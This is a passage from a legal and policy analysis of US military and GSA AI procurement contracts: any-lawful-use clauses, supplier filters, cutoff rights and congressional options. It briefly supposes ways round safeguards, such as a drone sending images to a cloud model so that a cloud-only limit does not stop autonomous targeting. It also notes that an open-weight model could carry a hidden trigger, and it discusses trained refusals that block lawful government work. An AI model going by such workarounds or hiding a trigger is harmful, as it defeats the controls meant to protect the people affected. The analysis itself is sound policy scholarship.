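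They also argue that the government cannot contract away its power to legislate. This is true but proves less than they suggest, because the Pentagon can promise not to use a product in certain ways without preventing Congress from changing the law. In *Winstar* itself, Congress was free to change the banking rules, but the government was still liable for breaking its promises to the banks.

The published terms don't clearly make such a promise. The weapons clause refers to whatever policy "requires", with no date. Only the sentence on testing cites a dated directive, and Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of existing policy, not a commitment. Tillipman is more cautious and thinks the date offers limited support for OpenAI's claim. The surveillance terms cite the "FISA Act of 1978", the main statute on foreign intelligence surveillance, but 1978 is just the year Congress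 passed it. Congress has amended the act many times since, and nobody would read the contract as restoring the original version.

The main practical risk is that a change in Pentagon policy would loosen the contract. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that the Pentagon can change its policies at will but can't change the law. It could rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress. To prevent a rewrite from loosening the contract, OpenAI needed a sentence requiring the January 2023 version to apply even after the Pentagon replaced it. An unpublished part of the contract may include one.

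### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI says its contract wouldn't permit a fully autonomous weapon because it allows only cloud deployment. Such a weapon, OpenAI says, would need "edge deployment", which means running the model on a computer in or near the weapon. The contract language OpenAI has published does not mention the cloud, although SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement limits deployment to "cloud networks".

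The argument works for weapons that must operate without a connection, such as a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but not for all autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the definition doesn't depend on where the computing happens. A drone could circle a road for hours and send a photograph to a data center every 30 seconds. The model would choose a vehicle and return its position, and the drone's own guidance system would direct the attack. A language model that takes several seconds to answer could select a parked truck this way, though it would be too slow to steer a missile in its final moments.

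A model in the cloud could also help engineers write targeting software that later runs on a drone without the model. The published terms do not prohibit this. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its Pentagon work had to follow usage policies that barred developing or using weapons.

OpenAI also relies on its safety stack, which might detect the circling drone if the requests showed their purpose. Cloud-only deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical and gives OpenAI a chance to notice others, but it doesn't justify the company's statement that it is "confident that this cannot happen".

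### The excluded intelligence agencies

The March 2 exclusion covers the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. OpenAI's post says that serving them would require "a new agreement", while Altman called it "a follow-on modification" of the existing contract. A modification would be easier to arrange, but either would need OpenAI's consent.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained this exclusion, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. US officials have since supported OpenAI's account, telling reporters in May that the company's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA.

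The exclusion still has gaps. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes NSA staff, and whether an excluded agency could get another Pentagon office to run its requests. Combatant commands also have their own intelligence staffs, which are not agencies. Poulson reported that OpenAI had a contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command has long shared its commander with the NSA, but it is a military command, so the exclusion as OpenAI describes it would not apply to it.

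OpenAI has not presented the exclusion as permanent. Mulligan wrote in March that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", without saying what those were.

### Why the Pentagon accepted these safeguards

If OpenAI describes its technical arrangement accurately, the company can change a filter on a live service, which Anthropic could not do to a copy of Claude on a military network. This counts against Tillipman's suggestion that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling a system during an operation. On March 2, the day OpenAI announced the surveillance language that Altman had asked Michael for, Michael signed his memorandum warning that Anthropic might alter its model during combat, although the warning fit the powers OpenAI claims better than those Anthropic had.

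The Pentagon probably cared more about who decides which uses are acceptable. Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that would hold even when the government considered a use lawful. OpenAI accepted the government's standard and kept control of how its product works. This difference is important to a customer that objects to private companies limiting lawful operations, even if a filter might one day block more than Anthropic's written terms did.

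The March language fits this explanation. A Pentagon official told Axios that it showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The language at least shows that the Pentagon could agree to a written limit on purchased data once a company had accepted the any-lawful-use clause. The same official accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas", so bad feeling may also have played a part. The Pentagon had also just ordered Claude removed from its classified networks, which gave it a reason not to reject a replacement over its filters.

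In March, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, raised the possibility that the two sides understand the agreement differently. The published terms don't settle whether the "all lawful purposes" clause overrides the safety stack. Altman's remarks to staff suggest that the safeguards depend on the Pentagon's goodwill. According to Tillipman, Altman hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

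On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DW reported that the Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models could now support everyday operations too. With more suppliers on the same networks, the Pentagon has less reason to accept safeguards it dislikes.

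## The terms accepted by Google, xAI and other suppliers

OpenAI's classified agreement amended a prototype deal from the summer of 2025, when the Pentagon also signed with Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All of them except Anthropic later accepted an any-lawful-use clause. By May 2026, cloud companies, a chipmaker and a developer of open-weight models had also accepted a version of it. Google's terms became public mainly through one leak, and the other companies' terms are almost entirely secret.

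### The 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards on July 14, 2025. It wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million on each award, but the sums on record are much smaller. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement at up to $1,999,999 and Google's at $1,999,998. The database also reproduces the $200 million announcements, so the lower figures may cover only a first stage of work. If so, the companies had little revenue at stake at first and were probably interested mainly in the larger contracts that might follow.

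HigherGov lists both deals as "other transaction" agreements, the same kind that Anthropic signed. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that these agreements, which reduce bureaucracy, are also a perfect way to arrange "sweetheart deals". The agreements also make it hard for outsiders to determine a developer's rights.

The agreements with all four companies contain an "information sharing" provision, according to the contract papers that The Intercept described in September 2026. The Pentagon may give the developers datasets for testing their models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the developers brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, comment on its AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises. Google also agreed to report on how US adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

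A developer can learn from such briefings how the military hopes to use a model, but it would need an audit right to find out what was actually done. Anthropic had signed the same provision, yet when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had been used in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Claude had reached the military's targeting staff through Palantir, so even a good reporting clause in Anthropic's own agreement might not have covered their use of it.

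The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their future models. This gives them a formal way to tell the Pentagon, for example, that a model is too unreliable for a certain weapon, although the Pentagon can ignore the advice. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and she prefers independent assessment. Her objection is strongest when a developer is reassuring its customer. A developer's warning against using its own product deserves more trust, because the developer loses business by giving it.

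Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the papers cast doubt on the companies' red lines. All four agreed to refine their models for problems in areas like "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". She is right that the developers work closely with the military. But autonomous systems can include cargo drones and programs that defend networks, so a company could agree to this term and still refuse to let its model choose whom to kill.

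The Pentagon redacted the descriptions of work that it added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept did not report any clause giving any of the four companies audit or cutoff rights. This is weak evidence that no such clause exists, because The Intercept's account of the 2025 papers also omits Anthropic's two restrictions, which applied to the Pentagon at the time.

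### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Google had already left one military AI program, Project Maven, which the Pentagon used to analyze drone footage for targeting. Under its contract, Google used machine learning to identify and classify objects in images (Business Law Today, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, 2026). *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the program in 2018 and several resigned. Google's leaders first defended the work, then decided not to renew the contract.

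Google left Project Maven by declining to renew its contract when it ended, which any supplier can do without a cutoff right. The Pentagon got the work it had paid for and had time to find other companies. Maven continued without Google, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which later included Claude, grew out of the same program.

Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025. In December 2025, its Gemini models were the first to become available on GenAI.mil.

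### The leaked terms of Google's classified agreement

On April 28, 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post quotes the main terms. Both sides agree that Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for," mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, a category that covers choosing targets, unless there is "appropriate" oversight and control by humans. The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

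Reuters could not verify the report, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that it came from a single anonymous source. The permission for "lawful use" is now well established. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that an official in Emil Michael's office confirmed that language, and the Pentagon announced similar wording on the record three days later. The leak is still the only source for the exact wording of the limits, the disclaimer of a veto and the duty to adjust filters.

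Google's public sector unit told The Information that the agreement amended an existing contract. This was probably the 2025 prototype agreement.

### Why Google's stated limits may bind no one

Contract drafters normally use "shall" or "must" to create a duty. "Should" expresses a recommendation, and "not intended for" describes what the parties intended when they signed. OpenAI's published surveillance term has gaps, but it uses "shall not". Experts told Fortune that Google's wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

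The limits also end with a broad exception for uses under "appropriate" human oversight, a term the reported text does not define. The exception may cover surveillance as well as weapons, which would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as a human supervises it properly. Google's lawyers may have meant it to apply only to weapons, but the wording is unclear.

Google's lack of a veto would matter less if the limits were firm. A supplier can have an enforceable promise even if it cannot stop an operation, and Anthropic's restrictions worked roughly this way on military networks. If the Pentagon had promised that it "shall not" use Gemini for mass surveillance, Google could have alleged a breach afterward. But the stated limits are useful mainly for legal conduct, since the law already forbids the rest, and the agreement expressly denies Google any control over lawful decisions.

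Suppose a military office buys two years of license-plate sightings and asks Gemini to list everyone who drove to any of 30 political rallies. A filter blocks the request, and the office asks Google to adjust it. Google could cite the sentence about domestic mass surveillance. The office could answer that it bought the data legally, that an analyst will review the list, and that Google has no right to control the decision. The reported terms contain no exception that would let Google refuse to adjust a filter when the task conflicts with the stated limits.

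Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that prevented a lawful use. The reported wording is narrower and requires Google to help adjust "safety settings and filters". These are usually separate from the model, so the clause may not oblige Google to retrain Gemini when its training makes it refuse. The duty has a sensible purpose, because a unit whose legitimate request is blocked needs a quick fix, and a supplier's promise to help would address the Pentagon's complaint about the CDC incident. A better clause would have required Google to correct mistaken refusals while letting it keep the filters that enforce the two limits.

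The stated limits could still have some influence, although they would not stop the office with the license-plate data from asking again. A Pentagon lawyer might cite them when advising against a program, and a tribunal might use them to interpret an ambiguous term elsewhere in the agreement. Google could also cite them if it later refused to renew.

### How Google's terms compare with OpenAI's

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google's contract was more permissive than OpenAI's, because OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock agreed that Google lacked the kind of surveillance guarantee that OpenAI appeared to have, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of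 its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon did, Google either rejected those terms or accepted weaker ones. Bargaining power may explain the difference. In late February the Pentagon urgently needed a substitute for Claude, but by late April it had agreements with OpenAI and xAI. Google could also see that refusing might lead to its exclusion, since a federal appeals court had declined three weeks earlier to suspend Anthropic's. Or Google may have cared less about the safeguards. Under the leaked terms of Project Nimbus, it had already given up the power to suspend service for a breach of its policy.

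### Google's defense and its employees' objection

Google defended the deal without confirming its wording. A spokesperson said the company was proud to support national security in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and fleet maintenance. The spokesperson repeated Google's commitment to the "consensus" that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

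Google's more specific argument was about how it supplies the models. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the spokesperson called it responsible to provide "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", on industry-standard terms. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Google would control the logs and filters on its own servers, though it must help adjust the filters. The word "including" means that the models could also run on servers that Google does not operate.

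The description "industry-standard" is partly fair, because Google's ordinary business customers can already loosen some of Gemini's safety settings. It fits the rest of the reported agreement less well, because ordinary customers must follow a usage policy and Google can cut them off if they don't. The spokesperson's examples also don't represent the full scope of the permission, which covers mission planning and targeting as well as fleet maintenance.

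The day before the leak, more than 560 employees had signed an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse classified work. The letter had about 1,000 signatures within a week, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. The signatories argued that Google could avoid association with harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work, because otherwise such uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They did not ask for stricter contract terms.

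The employees were right that a supplier with no audit or cutoff rights can't rule out prohibited uses. But refusing all classified work would have kept Gemini out of uses that few of them would oppose, such as finding flaws in secret networks, and the Pentagon would have bought other models for the uses they did oppose. The employees also had less influence than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize.

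The DeepMind researcher conceded that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone, but worried more about precedent, because terms signed for today's models could be hard to tighten when more capable ones arrive. The Pentagon would have to agree to any amendment that tightened the terms.

### What is known about xAI's agreement

xAI agreed to supply its Grok models for classified networks during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nolan reports that it accepted "all lawful use". The Next Web describes the deal as having no apparent restrictions, but nobody has published its text. xAI could have negotiated limits that it has chosen not to advertise. It has given the public no reason to think so, and unlike OpenAI and Google it has announced no red lines for its military work.

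Some of xAI's other work suggests that it is willing to take on projects closely related to weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that xAI is competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. OpenAI is also taking part, on another company's team, where its models turn spoken commands into digital instructions. The contest is separate from the classified agreement, so neither company's role in it shows what that agreement allows.

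SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, has since acquired xAI, so the Pentagon now gets Grok from a company that also provides its satellite communications. The Pentagon would find it much harder to exclude SpaceX than Anthropic, which gives xAI informal leverage in any future dispute, regardless of the termination terms in its contract.

### The agreements announced on May 1

On May 1 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle, though press reports that day counted six or seven. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Inks AI Deal With Major Tech Firms*, the agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7. These are the Pentagon's security grades for cloud systems that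 hold classified data.

The Pentagon calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", though they sell very different products. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* sorts most of them by main product. What a company could withhold in a dispute depends on that product.

| Supplier | Main product | What it could withhold | Where its known terms come from |
|---|---|---|---|
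| Google | Gemini models and cloud computing | Service on machines it runs, and new models | The Pentagon for lawful use; one anonymous source for the rest |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok models and satellite communications | New models, and service if it runs the machines | The Pentagon and press reports, for lawful use only |
| Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Cloud computing | Computing power for every model on machines they run | The Pentagon, for lawful use only |
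| Nvidia | Chips | Future chips, software updates and repairs | The Pentagon, for lawful use only |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | Support and unreleased models | The Pentagon, for lawful use only |

Nobody has published an audit or cutoff clause for any of these suppliers, and the agreements may differ. One of the companies said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). "Requires" is stronger than the "should" in Google's leaked terms, but how much the promise restricts use depends on which situations it covers. The Pentagon was still negotiating with AWS late the evening before the announcement, so AWS at least seems to have done more than sign a standard form.

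A cloud host that runs the machines can have more practical power than a developer, because it can stop every model on them and see how much computing each account uses. Microsoft used such records when it cut off Israel's Unit 8200 in September 2025. Seven months later, it agreed to supply the Pentagon for any lawful operational use. It is not known whether the policy Microsoft enforced against Unit 8200 applies to that agreement.

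A cloud host's promise to the Pentagon may not determine how the Pentagon can use another company's model. If AWS runs a model under a license that prohibits surveillance, AWS can't give the Pentagon broader rights than it holds. The Pentagon would need the developer to drop the restriction, either directly or in its license to AWS. This is one reason to seek the same clause from both developers and hosts.

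Nvidia has the least control over how customers use its product. The same chip can run a weather forecast or a targeting program, and Nvidia does not see which once it has delivered the chip. The Intercept cites an August 2026 *New York Times* report on fully autonomous drones whose software runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips, and this would hurt customers. A shortage of new chips limited which models the NSA could run. But a refusal would affect every use of the chips, so it is a clumsy way to enforce a limit on one kind of weapon.

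### What open weights do to a cutoff right

DW describes Reflection as a startup making powerful open-source AI. An agency can keep running its copy of an open-weight model, so a right to cut off the agency mainly lets the developer stop its own work, such as adapting the model to military data or repairing a failed installation. The agency loses little if it can hire other engineers to do this work.

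Open weights can also undermine a developer's negotiated usage restrictions. If Reflection signed a contract that barred surveillance of Americans but published the same model under a license with no such limit, an agency could download the public copy and argue that the license permits the surveillance. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover every copy of the model the agency uses, including public ones. The Pentagon has not said whether it received a model that Reflection also publishes or a private version.

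Open weights solve the Pentagon's problem of a supplier that changes its mind. They give less protection against sabotage. A published model can contain a hidden trigger as easily as a secret one, although outside researchers can look for it. Open weights also leave the Pentagon responsible for running and securing the model, which it might prefer to pay someone else to do.

### Several suppliers on one platform

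The Pentagon has kept adding models since May. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on August 31 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified work, such as planning and logistics, and its terms may differ from those for classified networks. An official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier.

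Defense officials have said they also want to avoid depending on any one "set of limitations". With three models on one platform, a user can try Grok if Gemini blocks a request.

Having several suppliers also makes a cutoff less dangerous. If one developer suspended service over a suspected breach, staff could move urgent work to another model while the two sides argued. The Pentagon could therefore accept the risk of giving each supplier a narrow right to suspend service, with notice and time to move work elsewhere. But it has less need to offer that right now that so many companies have signed the any-lawful-use clause. A developer would probably have to ask for it before the Pentagon had other models that could replace its own.

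## Proposed rules on developer restrictions in federal AI contracts

The Pentagon obtained its any-lawful-use terms one supplier at a time. On March 6, 2026, two days after Anthropic received its designation letters, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed adding a similar term to all its AI contracts. GSA dropped that term in June. The clause it put into effect in October mostly protects government data, but it also affects what a developer can learn about how a customer uses its model.

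### GSA's March draft

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) traces the draft clause to an update of the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's large catalog of prenegotiated contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it did not define.

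Under GSA's proposal, the contractor would have given the government an irrevocable license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. GSA also proposed to regulate the system's behavior. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model. GSA specified that this would not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

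The clause would also have overridden any conflicting vendor terms and made the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That company would be vouching for an AI developer whose terms it had accepted by clicking through a web page and could not negotiate.

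The one exception was that when an agency placed an individual order, it and the contractor could agree to revise the paragraph containing the license and the ban on refusals. A developer could therefore have kept a restriction if the agency was willing, but it would have had to ask for each order.

### What the draft would have done to a developer's controls

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to read disability claimants' public social media posts and estimate which claimants are lying. Suppose also that this is legal but the developer's usage policy prohibits it. Under the March draft, the license would override the policy because the two conflict. The developer could not withdraw the license in protest before the contract ended.

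If a filter blocked the requests, the contractor would have to switch it off or adjust it for the agency, which it can do without changing the model's weights. The draft did not specify which policies are "discretionary". Filters required by statute presumably are not, but few statutes specify what models must decline, so most filters are probably discretionary, including those that block help with biological weapons. Removing those might suit a public-health laboratory, but the draft defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA, which for information technology includes state and local governments, so a county office with poor security could have claimed the same unfiltered model.

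A refusal trained into the model would have been more likely to stay in place. If the model declined to judge the claimants, the agency could ask the contractor to change the standing instructions sent with each request or to supply a version that refuses less, but it could not insist on retraining.

This would have given developers a bad incentive. A restriction enforced by a filter would have breached the contract, while the same restriction trained into the model would have been fairly safe. A developer that cared about a restriction would have had reason to train it in, even though testers find trained restrictions harder to predict and nobody can correct a mistaken refusal quickly. The D.C. Circuit later counted this sort of training against Anthropic.

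### Audits, suspension and model changes

The draft gave the government extensive rights to inspect the developer's product. An agency could run its own automated tests on the working system at any time without showing the contractor the questions. The contractor had to supply tools for recording everything done with government data, and summaries of the steps the system took to reach an answer. These records would have been very useful to an inspector general looking into the claimants' case.

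The developer would have seen much less. GSA required "eyes off" handling, meaning that the company's staff could look at government data, including prompts, answers and logs, only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The government could see a log of each time they did. The contractor could not use any of the data to inform its "strategy, operations or other business decisions", and had to delete it all when the contract ended. Dropping a customer for misuse is arguably a business decision, so a developer that came across the claimants' files while fixing a fault might have breached the contract by acting on what it had seen.

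Only the government received an express right to suspend use, which it could exercise until the contractor dealt with "performance issues".

The terms on model changes were more balanced. Before replacing a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. This is a good way to catch new faults. If the contractor identified a change that materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made the output worse, it also had to report the change within seven days.

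The reporting duty was aimed at changes that weaken guardrails. The government's lawyers told the California court that they feared an undisclosed new guardrail, but under the March wording a contractor had to report one only if it also reduced the system's performance or truthfulness. An agency would say that a refusal reduces performance, but a developer that considered the refused task improper might disagree. Because the clause was written to prevent surprises, it should have covered changes that strengthen guardrails as well as those that weaken them.

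### Objections and revisions

Contractors objected to many terms besides the license. CGP (2026), a coalition of federal contractors, said the clause should cover AI that directly produces what the government is buying, not AI that merely assists or is embedded in ordinary commercial tools. It also criticized a ban on any AI component made or controlled outside the United States, which would have applied to much open-source software.

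GSA published a revised draft on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares it with the original. The revised draft limits the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the commercially available features needed to fulfill it. GSA also removed the ban on refusals, according to Pullin and colleagues and to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US companies, and stated that contractors do not have to hand over source code, weights or trade secrets.

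The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but still found some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked GSA not to override contractors' commercial agreements. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted the clause limited largely to model developers. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, FedScoop reporter Will (2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had serious complaints. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

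GSA announced the final clause on September 28. The table tracks the terms that most directly affect a developer's control. The last column relies mainly on *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Its list of changes since June does not include a return of the broad license or the ban on refusals.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's license | Any lawful government purpose | The contract's or order's own purposes and scope | No reported change from June |
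| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned, but no retraining required | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance issues are fixed | Until performance issues are fixed | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

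The clause took effect on October 19, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts. It is a class deviation, so it stays in force until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. GSA had set no dates for the rulemaking when it issued the clause. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

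### What the final clause leaves a developer

The narrower license gives developers back some control over how their models are used. An agency that buys a model to translate documents has no license to profile benefit claimants with it, whatever the developer's usage policy says. But the agency's description of the work sets the limit, so an agency that wants more freedom can describe the work broadly. The clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms. GSA's general license clause also still applies to these purchases and forbids vendors to suspend service unilaterally, while the agency may now stop using the model at any time.

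The final clause also adds a definition that makes misuse harder for outsiders to detect. "Government usage context" covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works, or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records can qualify in combination even if none reveals anything on its own. Tillipman, who had proposed a similar test at a July listening session, told Will that the definition helps clarify what the government needs to protect (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

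The reason for it is sound, since a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from the volume and timing of an agency's queries. But Microsoft used records of this kind to confirm parts of the reporting on Unit 8200. The final clause lets hosting, support and security firms handle government data only as needed to perform the contract. It is hard to argue that enforcing the developer's own usage policy meets that test, so a developer that wants to do it should get permission in the contract.

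Another part of the clause could put pressure on refusals trained into a model. The March draft required models to follow "unbiased AI principles" from a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in models the government buys. GSA removed most of that language, to the relief of Tillipman and several advocacy groups, but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. If a model refuses to trace a protester and its response cites the value of privacy, an official could call that explanation ideological and suspend the model. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, saw a little room for officials to coerce vendors this way, though much less than in the earlier drafts.

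### The Pentagon's standard wording

Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials until July 8 to put standard any-lawful-use language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. The wording made public so far comes from individual agreements that predate that deadline. It differs by supplier, which suggests that suppliers were still signing individually negotiated terms that spring. None of it gives a supplier the right to audit use or cut off access.

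A bare any-lawful-use term would make a poor standard clause because it defines what the Pentagon may do with a model, but not whether the supplier may run a filter that blocks a lawful request or how long the supplier has to fix a mistaken refusal. Tillipman thinks the memorandum suggests an answer, since she reads its call for models "free from usage policy constraints" as covering technical guardrails and refusals as well as contract terms. GSA's March draft is the fullest public example of how officials might turn that reading into a clause. It also shows that doing so is difficult, because GSA did not go as far as requiring changes to the model's weights.

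When an ordinary procurement contract has no terms on the supplier cutting off service, the omission mostly helps the Pentagon, because the standard clauses apply and favor it. In an "other transaction" agreement, the same omission could leave the two sides arguing about whether the supplier may stop at all, with no agreed forum for resolving the dispute.

Pentagon offices can also buy through GSA's contracts, but GSA's June license covered only the work described in the order, while Hegseth wanted to allow any lawful use. A contracting officer could satisfy both policies by describing the work as any lawful military purpose, but GSA's license would then restrict very little.

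### Congress

Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 also requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Congress would therefore learn fairly soon if the Pentagon loosened the directive, and with it the contract terms that depend on it, but neither requirement would stop the change.

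At the end of April 2026, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Advocates hoped to add such limits to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which committees in both chambers expected to take up that summer. The report predates the committees' work, so it does not show what the fiscal 2027 bill contains.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted more openness about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Publishing the main terms would help because much of the dispute over OpenAI's and Google's agreements is about contract language that outsiders cannot read in full. A law could require the Pentagon to disclose usage limits and termination rights while keeping operational details secret.

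Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, asked Congress to check AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract, and to write a "five-second rule" for AI weapons into law. ARI argued that a human operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. An inspector could check compliance from a log of times, which nobody can do with the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But an officer could approve 80 targets in under seven minutes and still comply every time. Five seconds might also be too long for a ship's crew facing a fast missile, so the rule would need an exception for defensive systems, similar to the directive's. The rule would work better alongside a duty to show the operator the evidence for each target.

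Congress has come closer to acting on surveillance. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The bill would have stopped law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It had no provisions on language models, but it dealt with the practice that worried Amodei most, the bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans.

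A statute like that would reach further than Anthropic's restriction or OpenAI's because it would bind the agency no matter whose model it used, including an open-weight model running on the agency's own computers. It would also tighten existing contracts without renegotiation. Once Congress banned a purchase, an any-lawful-use clause would no longer cover it, so the flexibility that worries OpenAI's critics would help them.

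Protecting suppliers that refuse a term would take a different kind of bill. The D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic under Section 4713 because the court read "manipulate" to include open restrictions. Congress could specify that a restriction the supplier has disclosed is not, by itself, a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, and would lose only the power to keep the supplier's product out of other companies' Pentagon work because of that restriction.

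### Whether contracts should set military AI policy

Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. Agreements between an agency and a vendor lack the public debate and permanence of a statute. A vendor that disagrees with the government's reading of the law gets its remedy months or years later. She also notes that OpenAI's surveillance terms changed in March under pressure from users and employees, and that the public learned the new wording from a chief executive's social media post. Meanwhile, the administration is cutting back the general procurement rules, so more depends on what each agency and vendor negotiate.

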